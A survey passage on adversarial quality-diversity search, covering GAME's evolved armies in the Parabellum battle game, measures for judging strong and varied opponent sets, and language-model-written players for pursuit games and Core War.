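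Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2017), in *A comparison of illumination algorithms in unbounded spaces*, had already looked for archives that need no preset boundaries. One of their algorithms, Cluster-Elites, treats observed behaviors as possible cell centers and repeatedly removes the center with the closest neighbors until the desired number remain. They tested it in a maze with 16 families of routes to the goal. Cluster-Elites and versions of the older algorithms that widen their own boundaries did at least as well as versions given the boundaries from the start.

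GAME uses a simpler rule. Each cell's center is the behavior of an actual candidate, and every behavior belongs to the cell with the nearest center. The first 25 candidates become centers. After that, a candidate becomes a center only if it is farther from every existing center than the two closest centers are from each other. It then replaces one of those two. Any other candidate competes on fitness with the elite of its cell.

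For example, an archive might have three cells, with centers at 0, 1 and 5, and a descriptor that is a single number. The smallest gap between centers is 1. A candidate with behavior 3 is 2 away from its nearest center, which is more than the smallest gap, so it becomes a center. The center at 1 is closer to the rest of the archive than the one at 0, so it is removed, leaving centers at 0, 3 and 5. The smallest gap is now 2. A candidate at 4.5 is 0.5 from the center at 5, so it has to beat the elite of that cell.

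Moving the centers also moves the boundaries between cells. Suppose the best solution in the cell around 5 had behavior 3.5 and fitness 0.8. Once there is a center at 3, that solution falls outside the cell around 5. GAME drops it, even if the new candidate at 3 has a fitness of only 0.2, and restores the candidate that originally defined the center at 5 as that cell's elite. The best fitness in a region can therefore fall, which never happens in MAP-Elites. Anne and colleagues tried keeping all past elites as replacements, but this made little difference on most problems and took more memory and computing time.

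They compared the growing archive with fixed cells in a second game, in which two soft-bodied robots wrestle for the center of an arena. Of the 20 fixed cells per task, an average of only 4.6 ever held a robot. Median coverage was 30.8% with fixed cells and 38.8% with the growing archive, and the best robots from each were about equally strong. More fixed cells might have closed the gap, but the number of cells matters much less with the growing archive.

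Dominated Novelty Search, a newer QD algorithm, may produce more varied behaviors than the growing archive. When Anne and colleagues used it instead in the three simpler games, it covered more behaviors for one side in two of them, but produced weaker players in Pong and for one side of a chase game.

### Descriptors taken from video

The 2,560 numbers come from a video of the battle. GAME takes five evenly spaced frames and passes each through CLIP, an image model that turns a picture into a list of 512 numbers. CLIP's training on pictures and text from the internet teaches it to give similar lists to pictures with similar content. GAME joins the five lists into one and measures the distance between two battles b and b′ as

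dist(b, b′) = 1 − (b · b′) / (‖b‖ ‖b′‖)

This distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Straight-line distance becomes less informative in so many dimensions.

The idea comes from *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which used CLIP to find simulations that look different from one another. Among simulations of birds, the search rediscovered flocking and also found groups that circle or move in snaking lines. Replacing CLIP with a comparison of raw pixels made the results look clearly less varied to a human eye. Another image model, DINOv2, did almost as well as CLIP.

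When descriptors come from video, the tester doesn't have to choose features, which was the hardest decision in the earlier experiments. But the archive is harder to interpret. Cells in the warehouse example had labels such as "slow, few turns", whereas somebody has to watch the video to find out what kind of battle a cell in GAME's archive holds. Battles that look different may also require the same defense, and important differences may be hard to see from above.

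Anne and colleagues checked whether five frames are enough by recomputing the descriptors of 1,000 wrestling robots using between 1 and 50 frames. Each time, they repeated the clustering step that selects 50 of the robots. The overlap with the original selection reached about 40% at five frames, far more than with random descriptors, and did not rise with more frames. The overlap stays this low because the clustering is partly random, so the choice of next opponents also depends partly on chance.

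### The battle game

*Harnessing Language for Coordination* (Anne, Syrkis et al., 2024) introduced the battle game, later named Parabellum, to study how one person could command up to 2,000 units by giving instructions to a language model. Each of its three unit types beats one of the others. Archers shoot spearmen from a distance, cavalry reach archers before the archers can kill them, and spearmen outlast cavalry. The version used for GAME adds grenadiers, whose explosions hurt both sides, and healers.

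Each side has 32 units of each type, or 160 in total. The map is 100 meters wide, but a unit sees only what is within 15 meters. No unit can see an enemy at the start. At every time step, a unit can stand still, move, attack an enemy or heal an ally. The battle lasts at most 100 steps, and an army's fitness is the total health the enemy has lost by the end.

All 160 units of an army follow the same *behavior tree*, a branching list of conditions and actions. A unit works through the tree from left to right until it reaches an action it can carry out. In a small tree, for example, a healer with an ally in reach might heal the weakest ally; otherwise the unit would attack the closest enemy in reach, or, if it couldn't, move toward the closest enemy in sight. Because a condition can check the unit's type, a single tree can give healers and archers different jobs. Units can also coordinate to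 some extent, since one can mark a position on the map for others to go to.

To make a new army, GAME changes a tree at random. It deletes a branch (35% of the time), copies in a branch from another tree (30%), adds a new element (21%), or alters or replaces an existing one (7% each). Trees can grow to 100 conditions and actions. A tree is easier to read than a neural network, so a tester can see why an army behaved as it did.

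GAME can only discover behaviors built from six kinds of action and five kinds of condition, with target options such as "closest", "weakest" or "random". It can combine these in new ways, but it cannot produce an army that lays mines or jams radios, because there is no action for either.

Within these limits, some tactics were generally useful. In all three runs of one version, the armies came to prefer attacking either a random enemy or the farthest one in reach. Choosing targets at random spreads the damage, so fewer units waste attacks on an enemy that is about to die. Attacking distant enemies keeps the grenadiers' explosions away from their own side. The armies also learned to stop half their sight range away from a marked position, which saves the time needed to reach the exact spot.

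### What each part of the algorithm contributes

Anne and colleagues ran several versions of GAME three times each and then held a tournament for every run. In each tournament, each of the 1,000 red armies that had served as tasks fought each of the 1,000 blue ones, for one million battles in total. To measure coverage, they projected the descriptors of all these battles onto the two directions along which the descriptors varied most, and laid a grid of 100 by 100 cells over the result.

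These two directions contain 22% and 12% of the variance. The coverage figures therefore leave out about two thirds of the differences between battles, and two battles in the same cell may look quite different. The grid also favors the versions that searched for visual variety, because it measures visual variety.

The version with a hand-made descriptor is at a disadvantage for this reason. It sorted armies by their average remaining health and the length of the battle. It covered much less of the grid than the versions with CLIP, and its coverage varied more from run to run. But its best armies were strong, perhaps because both features are closely related to winning. This favors hand-made descriptors if a tester mainly wants dangerous opponents.

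A "quality-only" version, which kept a single army per task, also lost most of the variety, and its QD-score was far below the full algorithm's. In one run, it stopped producing new kinds of challenge after eight generations.

The "diversity-only" version ignored fitness when filling its archives, much as novelty search does. It had slightly higher coverage than the other versions and only a slightly lower QD-score. But a high QD-score doesn't always mean that the armies are strong, because it counts the health an army destroys, which can be high merely because the enemy fought badly. To measure strength more fairly, Anne and colleagues took the ten best armies per side from each run, had them all fight one another, and computed Elo ratings, as in chess. The strongest armies came from a version of GAME that used both fitness and diversity.

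That version dropped the standard version's preference for smaller trees when breaking ties, a change the researchers had expected to be harmless. The preference was there because small trees are easier to understand. Without it, the trees grew larger, and the armies used a wider mix of actions and won significantly more. Anne and colleagues conclude that pruning removes parts of a tree that do nothing yet but could become useful after a later change. Size alone does not explain the gain, since the diversity-only trees grew steadily without a similar increase in the variety of actions.

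Each version was run only three times, so small differences between versions mean little. The ratings are based on many armies, but armies from the same run share ancestors, so they are not independent evidence.

### Healing the archers

In one of the three runs without the preference for small trees, the two sides seem to have responded to each other. Over the generations, the share of red elites that attacked the weakest enemy archers rose from 0% to 40%, and the share of blue elites that healed their archers rose from 1% to 30%. Anne and colleagues interpret this as an arms race in which blue evolved a defense against red's new tactic.

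The explanation is plausible, because healing archers is useful mainly when the enemy is shooting at them. A search against a fixed red side that ignored archers would have been unlikely to find this tactic. But the other two runs showed no such pattern, and the researchers did not test the cause, for instance by evolving blue armies against red ones that cannot single out archers. The result shows that GAME can produce what looks like an arms race, but it is not enough to reliably estimate how often this happens.

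A more general measure is whether each generation still poses new challenges. Anne and colleagues counted an army as new if it ranked its opponents in an order that no army from an earlier generation had produced. About 80% of the armies were new in the second and third generations, and about 60% were by the end of the run. If any change of order counts, an army can easily qualify as new, because swapping two of its hundreds of opponents is enough.

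The tournament that carries old armies over into the new archives contributes to the decline. Without it, every generation started from random trees, and around 90% of the armies were new throughout the run. But starting over slowed the search, and this version had neither the best variety nor the strongest armies. Using the tournament makes sense if a tester prefers more refined opponents to unfamiliar ones.

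Luck could explain some of the results, as it could for MADRID, because Parabellum includes random events and every battle used the same random seed. Anne and colleagues therefore repeated a tournament with a new seed. The new ranking of the armies correlated with the old one at about 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. The overall ranking is fairly dependable, but it averages over many opponents, so the check is weaker evidence about any single archive entry, which rests on one battle.

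### Evolving one side or both

The wrestling game allowed a direct comparison with a search that evolves only one side. Each robot is a square of 5 by 5 blocks, some of which swell and shrink in a fixed rhythm. Evolution shapes the body, and the robot has no controller to react to its opponent. A robot's fitness is the share of time it spends closer to the center than its opponent. A robot that hardly moves can therefore get a perfect score if its opponent also hardly moves and is slightly farther from the center.

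The one-sided search evolved robots against a fixed set of random opponents, using as many simulations as GAME used across all its generations. Its median coverage was 42.5%, higher than GAME's 38.8%, but GAME's robots were faster and significantly stronger in a tournament. More speed doesn't help a robot that already beats slow random opponents, but GAME replaces its opponents with better ones.

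GAME's lower coverage probably comes from emptying its archives every generation, which forces it to find the same behaviors again. Later generations also didn't add new kinds of bodies. When the researchers sorted the robots from one run into five types, they found all five in the first generation. Most types then became better at wrestling, and one disappeared from the blue side in the last generation.

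A third experiment evolved decks for Hearthstone, the card game from the CMA-ME experiment. A simple fixed program played all the decks, and the descriptor was the mean and spread of the cards' costs. GAME evolved the decks of two character classes against each other. The one-sided search, ordinary MAP-Elites, evolved each class's decks against the other class's fixed starting deck. Both methods had 40,000 evaluations per side and 1,000 cells, but GAME divided its cells among 50 opponents. The experiment covered five pairs of classes, and the table shows averages over the ten sides, with all decks scored against the starting decks.

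| | GAME | One-sided search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 33% | 67% |
| QD-score | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| Best margin of victory (at most 30) | 25.8 | 26.3 |

The one-sided search covered twice as much as GAME. GAME's best decks did almost as well against the starting decks as the one-sided search's did, although GAME's had not evolved against those decks. When the two methods' decks played each other, GAME's were significantly better on seven of the ten sides, and the differences on the other three were not significant.

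Evolving both sides gave stronger opponents in both games, but less variety. The comparison favors GAME because the one-sided searches trained against random robots and basic starting decks. A one-sided search against strong opponents might have done much better, and testers who have a capable system to attack can run one. The card game results suggest that these testers will find more kinds of opponents by spending their whole budget on that system than by evolving both sides.

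The decks also show how much the results depend on the program that plays them. It is good at using minions, cards that put fighters on the table, but ignores combinations of cards. Every deck that GAME evolved had at least 26 minions among its 30 cards, although minions make up only 65% of the available cards. With a better player, the search would probably have found quite different decks.

### From game armies to real opponents

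Anne and colleagues mention military conflict, economic regulation and cybersecurity as areas with adversarial problems, but they tested GAME only on games. In Parabellum, which is very abstract, units know the exact position, type and health of everything in sight, never mistake a friend for an enemy, and always carry out the shared plan. A tactic that works under these conditions may fail when sensors are faulty or radio contact is lost.

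Parabellum is also symmetrical, with the same units on both sides. In a contest between a patrol robot and an intruder, one side may be much stronger from the start. The weaker side's attempts then all fail in much the same way, and neither side can learn much from the other. Anne and colleagues name this as a limitation of their battle experiment.

GAME needs only a score and a video from the simulator, so a tester could replace Parabellum with a more realistic one. The obstacle is the number of simulations. If each battle took two minutes, roughly as long as one run of the shared-table task, 2 million battles would take more than seven years in sequence, or four weeks with 100 running in parallel.

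## Measuring whether a set of opponents is both strong and varied

GAME, the algorithm that evolved the two armies, ends with a set of players for each side. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne and colleagues argue that the usual scores for judging these sets fail when both sides vary. They propose six others and use them to test a better way of choosing the opponents for each new generation.

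### Why the usual scores mislead

As the battle game showed, a player can score well only because its opponent is weak, so the highest fitness is poor evidence of strength. A search that kept a motionless defender could reach the same perfect 1.0 as one with excellent attackers.

Coverage is misleading because the behavior descriptor also depends on both players, so variety in either one can fill cells. Fifty identical attackers that drive straight ahead would produce fifty different videos if each met a defender that moved differently. The QD-score has both problems.

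The remedy is to give every player the same opponents. Anne and colleagues take the final sets from all the searches they want to compare, pool the players on each side, and have every player in one pool play every player in the other. One type of opponent would not be enough. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) explains that in games with cycles like rock-paper-scissors, the result against a single type cannot show how strong a strategy is.

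### Two intruders and three guards

Suppose a search for warehouse intruders has found one that sprints and one that creeps, and each plays against three patrol robots. The scores are invented. An intruder wins if it scores above 0.5, and the patrol robot's score is 1 minus the intruder's.

| | Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinter | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Creeper | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

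The sprinter does best against guard 1 and worst against guard 3, and the creeper does the opposite. In ranking-based diversity, two opponents differ if they put the other side's players in different orders. Anne and colleagues number the ranks from 0 for the lowest score to n − 1 for the highest, where n is the number of players on the other side, and rescale each rank r to

2r/(n − 1) − 1

The sprinter's list of ranks becomes (1, 0, −1) and the creeper's (−1, 0, 1). The distance between them is √8, or about 2.8, the largest possible with three guards. A second sprinter might take another corridor and look quite different on video, but if he scores 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, his list is the same as the first sprinter's and the distance is zero.

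The idea comes from *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), which evolved obstacle courses for simulated walking robots. A robot that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it comes first where it has to step over high stumps. A course with stumps therefore ranks the robots differently and counts as a new kind of challenge. The method needs only scores, so nobody has to choose which features to compare.

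Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, supply mathematics that helps to explain what the orders reveal. They call a game transitive if the result depends only on the difference between two players' strengths:

result(v, w) = strength(v) − strength(w)

In such a game, every attacker would do best against the weakest defender and worst against the strongest, so the defenders would rank in the same order for every attacker. The order differs between attackers only if some attackers are especially suited to some defenders.

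But a ranking ignores margins. Scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 give the same ranking as the sprinter's, so tiny differences can look like a new kind of opponent. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by clipping very high and very low scores before ranking, so all hopeless failures get the same score. The version for GAME doesn't clip scores.

### The six measures

f(a, d) is the score of attacker a against defender d. The table shows each measure applied to the two intruders as a set. A tester can judge a set of defenders the same way by swapping the roles.

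| Measure | Definition | Intruders | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | largest share of defenders that any one attacker beats | 67% | an attacker that usually wins |
| Elo score | highest place of any attacker in an Elo ranking, from 0% to 100% | 100% | an attacker that beats strong defenders |
| Robustness | max over a of min over d of f(a, d) | 0.3 | an attacker without a serious weakness |
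| Coverage | share of ranking clusters that the set fills | 100% | the widest range of challenges, including weak ones |
| Expertise | min over d of max over a of f(a, d) | 0.6 | a specialist against every defender |
| Adversarial QD-score | fewest defenders needed to make every attacker lose at least once | 2 | a set that only varied defenders can beat |

The sprinter has the higher win rate, with two wins out of three. The creeper is more robust, because its worst score is 0.3 and the sprinter's is 0.2. For expertise, the best scores against the three guards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and the lowest of these is 0.6. So every guard loses to at least one intruder in the set, although neither intruder beats all three.

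Robustness measures how well an attacker does without knowing which defender it will face, while expertise measures how well a side does when it knows the defender and can send the specialist best suited to it. Knowing the defender can only help, so expertise is never lower than robustness.

The adversarial QD-score is 2 because guard 3 beats the sprinter but not the creeper, and another guard has to beat the creeper. A score of 1 would mean that a single defender beats the whole set, as would an expertise below 0.5.

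To measure coverage, Anne and colleagues group the ranking lists of all attackers in the pool into as many clusters as a set has members. They then count the clusters that contain a member of that set.

Elo ratings assume that an attacker with rating r meets a defender with rating s and wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−α(r − s)))

where α sets the scale. Anne and colleagues prefer Elo to a plain win rate because it gives more credit for beating strong opponents. In a complete tournament this should make little difference. Every attacker meets the same defenders, so under this formula a higher rating always means more expected wins, and ratings fitted to the results put the attackers in order of their wins (counting a draw as half). That would explain why the two measures agreed closely in the experiments. Elo is more useful when each player has met only some of the opponents.

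### What copies do to the scores

Adding two exact copies of guard 3 lowers the sprinter's win rate from 67% to 40% and raises the creeper's from 33% to 60%, making the creeper the better intruder by this measure. Robustness, expertise and the adversarial QD-score do not change, because they depend on the extremes and not on the number of guards of each kind.

*Deviation Ratings* (2025) lists this sensitivity to copies as a weakness of both simple averages and Elo. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that even near-copies distort Elo, and that Elo cannot represent rock-paper-scissors relations. Sensitivity to copies matters for a tournament that pools many runs of similar algorithms, because those runs may well have found similar players. Anne and colleagues themselves warn that the absolute win rate depends on the pool.

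*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) introduced *Nash averaging*, which avoids the problem. It weights each opponent by how often a side playing optimally would use it. In the example, the defense's best mixture uses guard 2 three quarters of the time, guard 3 one quarter, and guard 1 never. Against this mixture, the sprinter scores 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the creeper also scores 0.5. Any copies of guard 3 would split its one-quarter weight. Anne and colleagues did not use Nash averaging, but they suggest connecting their measures to game theory in future work.

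### Four ways to choose the next opponents

At the end of each generation, GAME has to pick some of the new elites as fixed opponents, or tasks, for the other side. The paper compares four ways of doing this:

- **Behavior**, the original method, takes the fittest elite from each group of similar-looking battles.
- **Random** picks elites blindly.
- **Ranking** has every elite play every current task, groups the elites by their ranking lists, and takes the one with the highest average score from each group.
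- **Pareto** uses the same tournament but treats each task as a separate goal. It prefers elites that no other elite dominates, meaning that no other does at least as well against every task and better against one.

In the warehouse example, Pareto selection would keep the sprinter and the creeper but drop the second sprinter, who does worse than the first against all three guards. Ranking would group the two sprinters together and keep the first.

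### Pong, cat-and-mouse, pursuers-and-evaders

Anne and colleagues tested the four methods on three small games, with a small neural network controlling each side. They again used the image model CLIP to compute the descriptor, but from one picture showing the paths of the whole game instead of five video frames.

In Pong, two paddles return a ball that speeds up by 5% with every hit. Fitness is the share of points won, or 0.5 if nobody scores.

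In cat-and-mouse, the cat moves at 2 meters per second and has a minimum turning radius of 1 meter. The mouse moves at half that speed but can turn instantly. The cat has five seconds to catch the mouse. It scores between 0.5 and 1 if it succeeds, depending on how quickly it makes the catch, and between 0 and 0.5 if it fails, depending on how close it came.

In pursuers-and-evaders, two pursuers chase two equally fast evaders around a closed arena with an obstacle in the middle. The pursuers win only if they catch both evaders within five seconds.

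Each run had ten generations, with 50 tasks and 20 cells per task. Ranking and Pareto used 50,000 games per generation for their tournament and 100,000 for the search. Behavior and Random used all 150,000 for the search, so all four methods played 1.5 million games per run. Each method had 20 runs in each game.

### Stronger players, but not always more coverage

The table shows the win rate of the best player in the final set. Each entry is the median of 20 runs, with the range of the middle half of the runs in parentheses.

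| Side | Ranking | Pareto | Behavior | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, left | 59.8% (58.4–60.8) | 59.9% (58.0–61.3) | 53.8% (52.7–54.8) | 54.0% (49.8–55.1) |
| Pong, right | 64.1% (62.5–65.9) | 61.7% (60.8–63.1) | 57.5% (55.9–60.2) | 58.3% (57.0–59.7) |
| Cat | 56.7% (51.0–60.6) | 52.6% (48.4–59.3) | 42.0% (36.4–46.8) | 39.5% (35.1–44.7) |
| Mouse | 87.4% (86.5–88.4) | 87.7% (87.3–88.3) | 85.2% (84.9–85.7) | 85.3% (84.7–85.7) |
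| Pursuers | 48.0% (46.0–50.1) | 45.2% (42.1–46.0) | 37.5% (36.2–41.2) | 41.5% (37.7–43.1) |
| Evaders | 91.9% (91.0–92.4) | 90.9% (89.7–92.0) | 90.6% (89.0–91.1) | 89.1% (88.3–90.2) |

Ranking was best or within 0.3 points of the best everywhere. The gains were largest for the cat and the pursuers, the sides for which winning was harder. On their project page, Anne and colleagues call Ranking's advantage over Pareto slight but significant. They suspect that Pareto weights quality a little too heavily.

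The methods differ more in expertise. The median for Ranking's cats was 0.81 (0.75–0.82), which corresponds to a catch after about 1.9 seconds. So in a typical run, each of the 4,000 mice in the pool was caught within that time by at least one cat in the set, while the best single cat beat only 57% of the mice. With Behavior, the median was 0.47 (0.45–0.48), so at least one mouse escaped all 50 cats.

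Coverage gives a different picture:

| Side | Ranking | Pareto | Behavior | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, left | 40% (34–42) | 46% (42–48) | 54% (50–56) | 52% (49.5–54.5) |
| Pong, right | 49% (44–54) | 46% (42–48) | 44% (43.5–51) | 46% (44–50) |
| Cat | 58% (56–62.5) | 56% (50–58.5) | 48% (46–52) | 55% (51.5–58) |
| Mouse | 62% (58–64) | 52% (48–56.5) | 47% (40–48.5) | 53% (50–58) |
| Pursuers | 52% (47.5–56) | 44% (40–48.5) | 54% (50–58) | 55% (54–60) |
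| Evaders | 55% (50–58) | 42% (37.5–46) | 49% (47.5–56) | 56% (52–60) |

Random had the highest coverage on both sides of pursuers-and-evaders, though only by a few points, which is surprising because coverage uses the same ranking lists that the Ranking method tries to diversify. This can happen because coverage also counts players that lose to almost everyone in an unusual order. Random's pursuers covered 55% of the clusters with a median expertise of 0.49 (0.48–0.49), so in most runs some pair of evaders beat all of them. Ranking's pursuers covered 52% with a median expertise of 0.58, but a wider range (0.49–0.76). Balduzzi and colleagues designed their measure of diversity to exclude agents that "lose in new and surprising ways". A tester looking for dangerous opponents should likewise give expertise more weight than coverage.

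The large difference in Pong is harder to interpret because many games end in a tie. The sorting step still gives tied opponents different ranks, so some of the variety may be an artifact of the sorting.

Robustness stayed below 0.5 in all three games, so no search found an unbeatable player. The adversarial QD-score had a median of at most 3, so three well-chosen opponents were usually enough to beat each of the 50 players in a set at least once. Anne and colleagues conclude that these games, or the small networks that play them, don't allow many different winning strategies. How much Ranking helps in a richer game is still unknown.

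Ranking also picked the final 50 players, which could alone explain its advantage. To check this, Anne and colleagues used Ranking to pick the final players from every method's archives. The best pursuers then won 48.3% (46.2–51.0) when Ranking had also chosen the opponents during the search, and 38.4% (36.9–42.5) when Behavior had chosen them. Most of the benefit therefore comes from facing better-chosen opponents during the search.

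### Dominated Novelty Search in place of the growing archive

A reviewer suggested trying another rule for what each archive keeps. Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, do without cells. They score each solution by its mean distance in behavior to the k nearest solutions that are fitter than it:

score(i) = (1/k) Σ dist(i, j), summed over the k nearest fitter solutions j

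The fittest solution gets an infinite score, and the archive keeps the solutions with the highest scores. With k = 1, every other solution's score is its distance from the nearest fitter solution. Suppose three intruders have behaviors 0, 1 and 5 and fitness 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The second scores 1, its distance from the first, and the third scores 4, its distance from the second. If the archive has room for two, it keeps the first and the third. The third stays despite having the lowest fitness because no fitter intruder behaves similarly.

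This rule needs no boundaries or distance threshold, so it suits descriptors with many dimensions. In maze tests that recorded up to 30 points of a robot's path, it had significantly higher coverage and QD-scores than MAP-Elites. With simulated walking robots, it beat MAP-Elites on two tasks where some behaviors were impossible, and did about equally well on a third, where the grid fitted the behaviors.

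In GAME, the new rule produced more variety in some cases and weaker players in others. Anne and colleagues combined it with Ranking, using k = 5, and repeated the tournament with the extra players in the pool. The pursuers' coverage was 56% (54–58), compared with 50% (46–54.5) with the growing archive. On the left side of Pong, the win rate fell from 59.7% (57.9–61.0) to 55.4% (52.6–57.6).

With the larger pool, win rates for the original methods' pursuers were nearly the same as before, at 47.4% (45.8–49.3) for Ranking and 37.3% (35.6–40.2) for Behavior. The expertise of Ranking's pursuers fell from 0.58 to 0.50 (0.49–0.73). Expertise depends on the single hardest opponent, so adding opponents to the pool can lower a given set's expertise but never raise it.

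### What the tournament costs

To choose tasks by Ranking or Pareto, every elite has to play every current task. With T tasks and C cells per task, there are up to T × C elites, so the tournament takes

T × (T × C) = T² × C games

In the three small games this is 50² × 20 = 50,000 per generation. With the 100 tasks and 25 cells that Anne and colleagues used in the battle game, it would be 100² × 25 = 250,000, or two and a half times the 100,000 battles they used for the search itself. The original method needs only 100² = 10,000, for the small tournament that carries old armies over. With a slow military simulator, the larger number could make the method unusable.

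Only the games of the chosen elites help to start the next generation, so in the small games 47,500 of the 50,000 results are used only for selection. Halving the number of tasks would cut the computation to a quarter. Anne and colleagues doubt that the full tournament is necessary and want to estimate the rankings from fewer games, but they have not yet tested how few would be enough.

The final comparison also takes a lot of computation. With 50 players from each of 20 runs of four methods, each side has 4,000 players, which makes 16 million games. Only researchers comparing algorithms need a tournament of that size. For a tester with one finished system, there are no rankings to compare, and robustness and expertise both reduce to the highest fitness. To use ranking-based diversity, the tester would need several defenders, such as earlier versions of the system or the same system with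 different settings. Playing 1,000 attackers against ten versions would take 10,000 simulations.

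## Opponents written as programs by language models

The searches described so far created new opponents by randomly changing numbers, network weights or behavior trees. A language model can instead read an opponent's program and write a new version. The rest of the quality-diversity loop can stay the same. The new opponent plays and is then either added to the archive or discarded.

Random changes work badly on ordinary code because most of them break it. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) randomly replaced, inserted or cut pieces of text in short Python programs that steer a pursuer or an evader in a chase. None of the resulting programs ran. GAME avoided this problem by assembling its armies from a fixed set of legal parts. Dharna and colleagues then allowed only hand-designed edits, such as swapping one number for another, and about half of the programs ran.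 But even after 100,000 rounds, the programs filled at most 4 of the 625 cells in a map of program types. The map sorts programs by the text of their code, so two pursuers that differ in a single number will share a cell even if they drive quite differently. The map may therefore make this method look worse than it is.

A language model can change a whole strategy in one step, for instance from moving in a circle to following a sine wave, and correct the program if it crashes. It can also draw on more of the archive at once. Lim, Flageat and Cully note in *Large Language Models as in-context AI generators for Quality-Diversity* that quality-diversity searches usually combine only one or two stored solutions to make a new one. The drawback is that the new programs depend on what the model learned in training.

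### Pursuers and evaders in Python

*Quality-Diversity Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced a search in which a language model writes the programs that play both sides. Their 2025 paper compares it with simpler versions. The game resembles cat-and-mouse from the previous section. The pursuer moves 0.01 units per time step and has a minimum turning radius of 0.1, while the evader moves 0.006 units but can turn instantly. The pursuer has 1,000 steps to catch the evader. If it takes n steps, the evader scores n/1000 and the pursuer scores 1 − n/1000. Each pair plays 100 games from random starting positions.

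The search begins with one simple handwritten program per side. The first pursuer heads for the evader's current position, and the first evader changes direction at random every 20 steps. To make a new pursuer, the search does the following:

1. Pick a pursuer and an evader from the two archives at random and let them play.
2. Give the language model (GPT-4o) both programs, the result, and the stored pursuers most similar to the chosen one. Ask for a pursuer that is different from all of these.
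3. Have the model correct the new program until it runs quickly and without errors.
4. Turn the code into an *embedding*, a list of 64 numbers from a model trained to give similar texts similar lists. Use it to find the most similar programs in the archive.
5. Ask the language model whether the new program is really new compared with these. If the answer is yes, add it to the archive.
6. If the answer is no, let the new program and its single nearest neighbor play against the opposing archive, and keep the better one.

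Step 6 resembles novelty search with local competition, except that it finds the nearest programs by their code and not by anything measured in the game. Nobody has to choose features or divide them into cells, so Dharna and colleagues call the method a "dimensionless" version of MAP-Elites.

They compared it with three simpler searches, which also used the language model:

- **Quality only** keeps one program per side and asks the model to improve it against the current opponent.
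- **Novelty only** adds every program that the model considers new and never replaces one.
- **Open loop** shows the model the previous program but no results, and asks for another.

Each search ran three times and produced 250 programs per side.

### More variety, but not clearly better players

To measure variety, Dharna and colleagues projected all the embeddings onto two dimensions and divided the plane into a 25-by-25 grid. Quality-Diversity Self-Play and the novelty-only search filled significantly more cells than the other two searches (p = 0.0042 for pursuers and 0.0067 for evaders).

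Quality-Diversity Self-Play also had the highest average QD-score, but its lead was statistically significant only for evaders (p = 0.0195). For pursuers, p was above 0.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

In a tournament between each method's best programs and several handwritten ones, Quality-Diversity Self-Play was the only method with strong players on both sides. The differences between the methods could again be due to chance, and the quality-only search produced the highest-rated evader. The later tests do not confirm the claim in the 2024 paper's abstract that the method finds better policies than quality-only or diversity-only versions.

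The open-loop search also found a pursuer that beat strong handwritten ones, even though the model received no game results. Dharna and colleagues suggest this is because textbooks and public code contain so many pursuit controllers. When a problem is this familiar, the model can supply good players from memory, and the archive mainly adds variety. Variety is still useful to a tester, but how well the method would do against an unusual system under test remains an open question.

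### What the programs do

Many of the programs use standard techniques from control engineering and computer science. Some pursuers predict the evader's next position with a Kalman filter or a linear regression. Others search through possible turns with Monte Carlo tree search or a small genetic algorithm, and these were among the strongest. Some evaders generate imaginary obstacles and steer around them. The best evaders were simple programs that estimated the pursuer's direction of approach from its past positions and moved away from where it was heading.

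As with GAME's behavior trees, an engineer can read such a program and look for its weak points. For example, one pursuer uses model predictive control: it plans several steps ahead and picks the best first move. Its code assumes that the evader will keep moving straight for the next ten steps. In that time the pursuer travels 0.1 units, the same as its turning radius. This suggests testing it against an evader that turns at the last moment.

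The names and comments in the code are less reliable. One published evader is supposed to learn to escape by Q-learning, a method that gradually favors actions with higher rewards, but its code sets the reward to minus the distance from the pursuer, so the evader earns more by moving closer. An archive that labeled programs by their own descriptions would wrongly list it as a learned escape strategy.

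### Core War and the Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a programming game from 1984 that is less familiar to language models. Small programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer, sharing a circular memory of 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. A warrior loses a thread (one of its running processes) when that thread executes an invalid instruction, so warriors write such instructions where their opponents may run them. Some bomb the memory with these instructions, some copy themselves to many places, and others scan for the enemy before attacking.

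A battle of T time steps between N warriors has N points to share. At each step, the warriors still alive divide N/T points equally:

fitness(i) = Σ (N/T) · Aᵢ(τ) / Σⱼ Aⱼ(τ), summed over τ = 1, …, T

where Aᵢ(τ) is 1 if warrior i is alive at step τ and 0 otherwise. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 0.5 points for the first half and 1 for the second, for a total of 1.5. The loser gets 0.5. Surviving therefore earns points, and eliminating the opponent earns more. Each result is an average over 20 battles with random starting places.

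The Digital Red Queen algorithm starts with one warrior and runs MAP-Elites to find a second that beats it. In the next round, it searches for a third that does well against the first two, and so on. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and revises stored ones. The behavior descriptor records how many threads a warrior starts and how many memory addresses it uses during the battles. At the end of each round, the fittest warrior becomes the champion and joins the opponents.

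In a first experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran a single round of evolutionary search, with 1,000 iterations, against each of 294 warriors written by people. Without any search, a warrior from the language model beat 1.7% of the human warriors on average. After the search, 89.1% of the human warriors lost to at least one evolved warrior, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. The best set of eight unevolved warriors beat 22.1% between them, but the comparison is uneven because the evolved group had 294 members.

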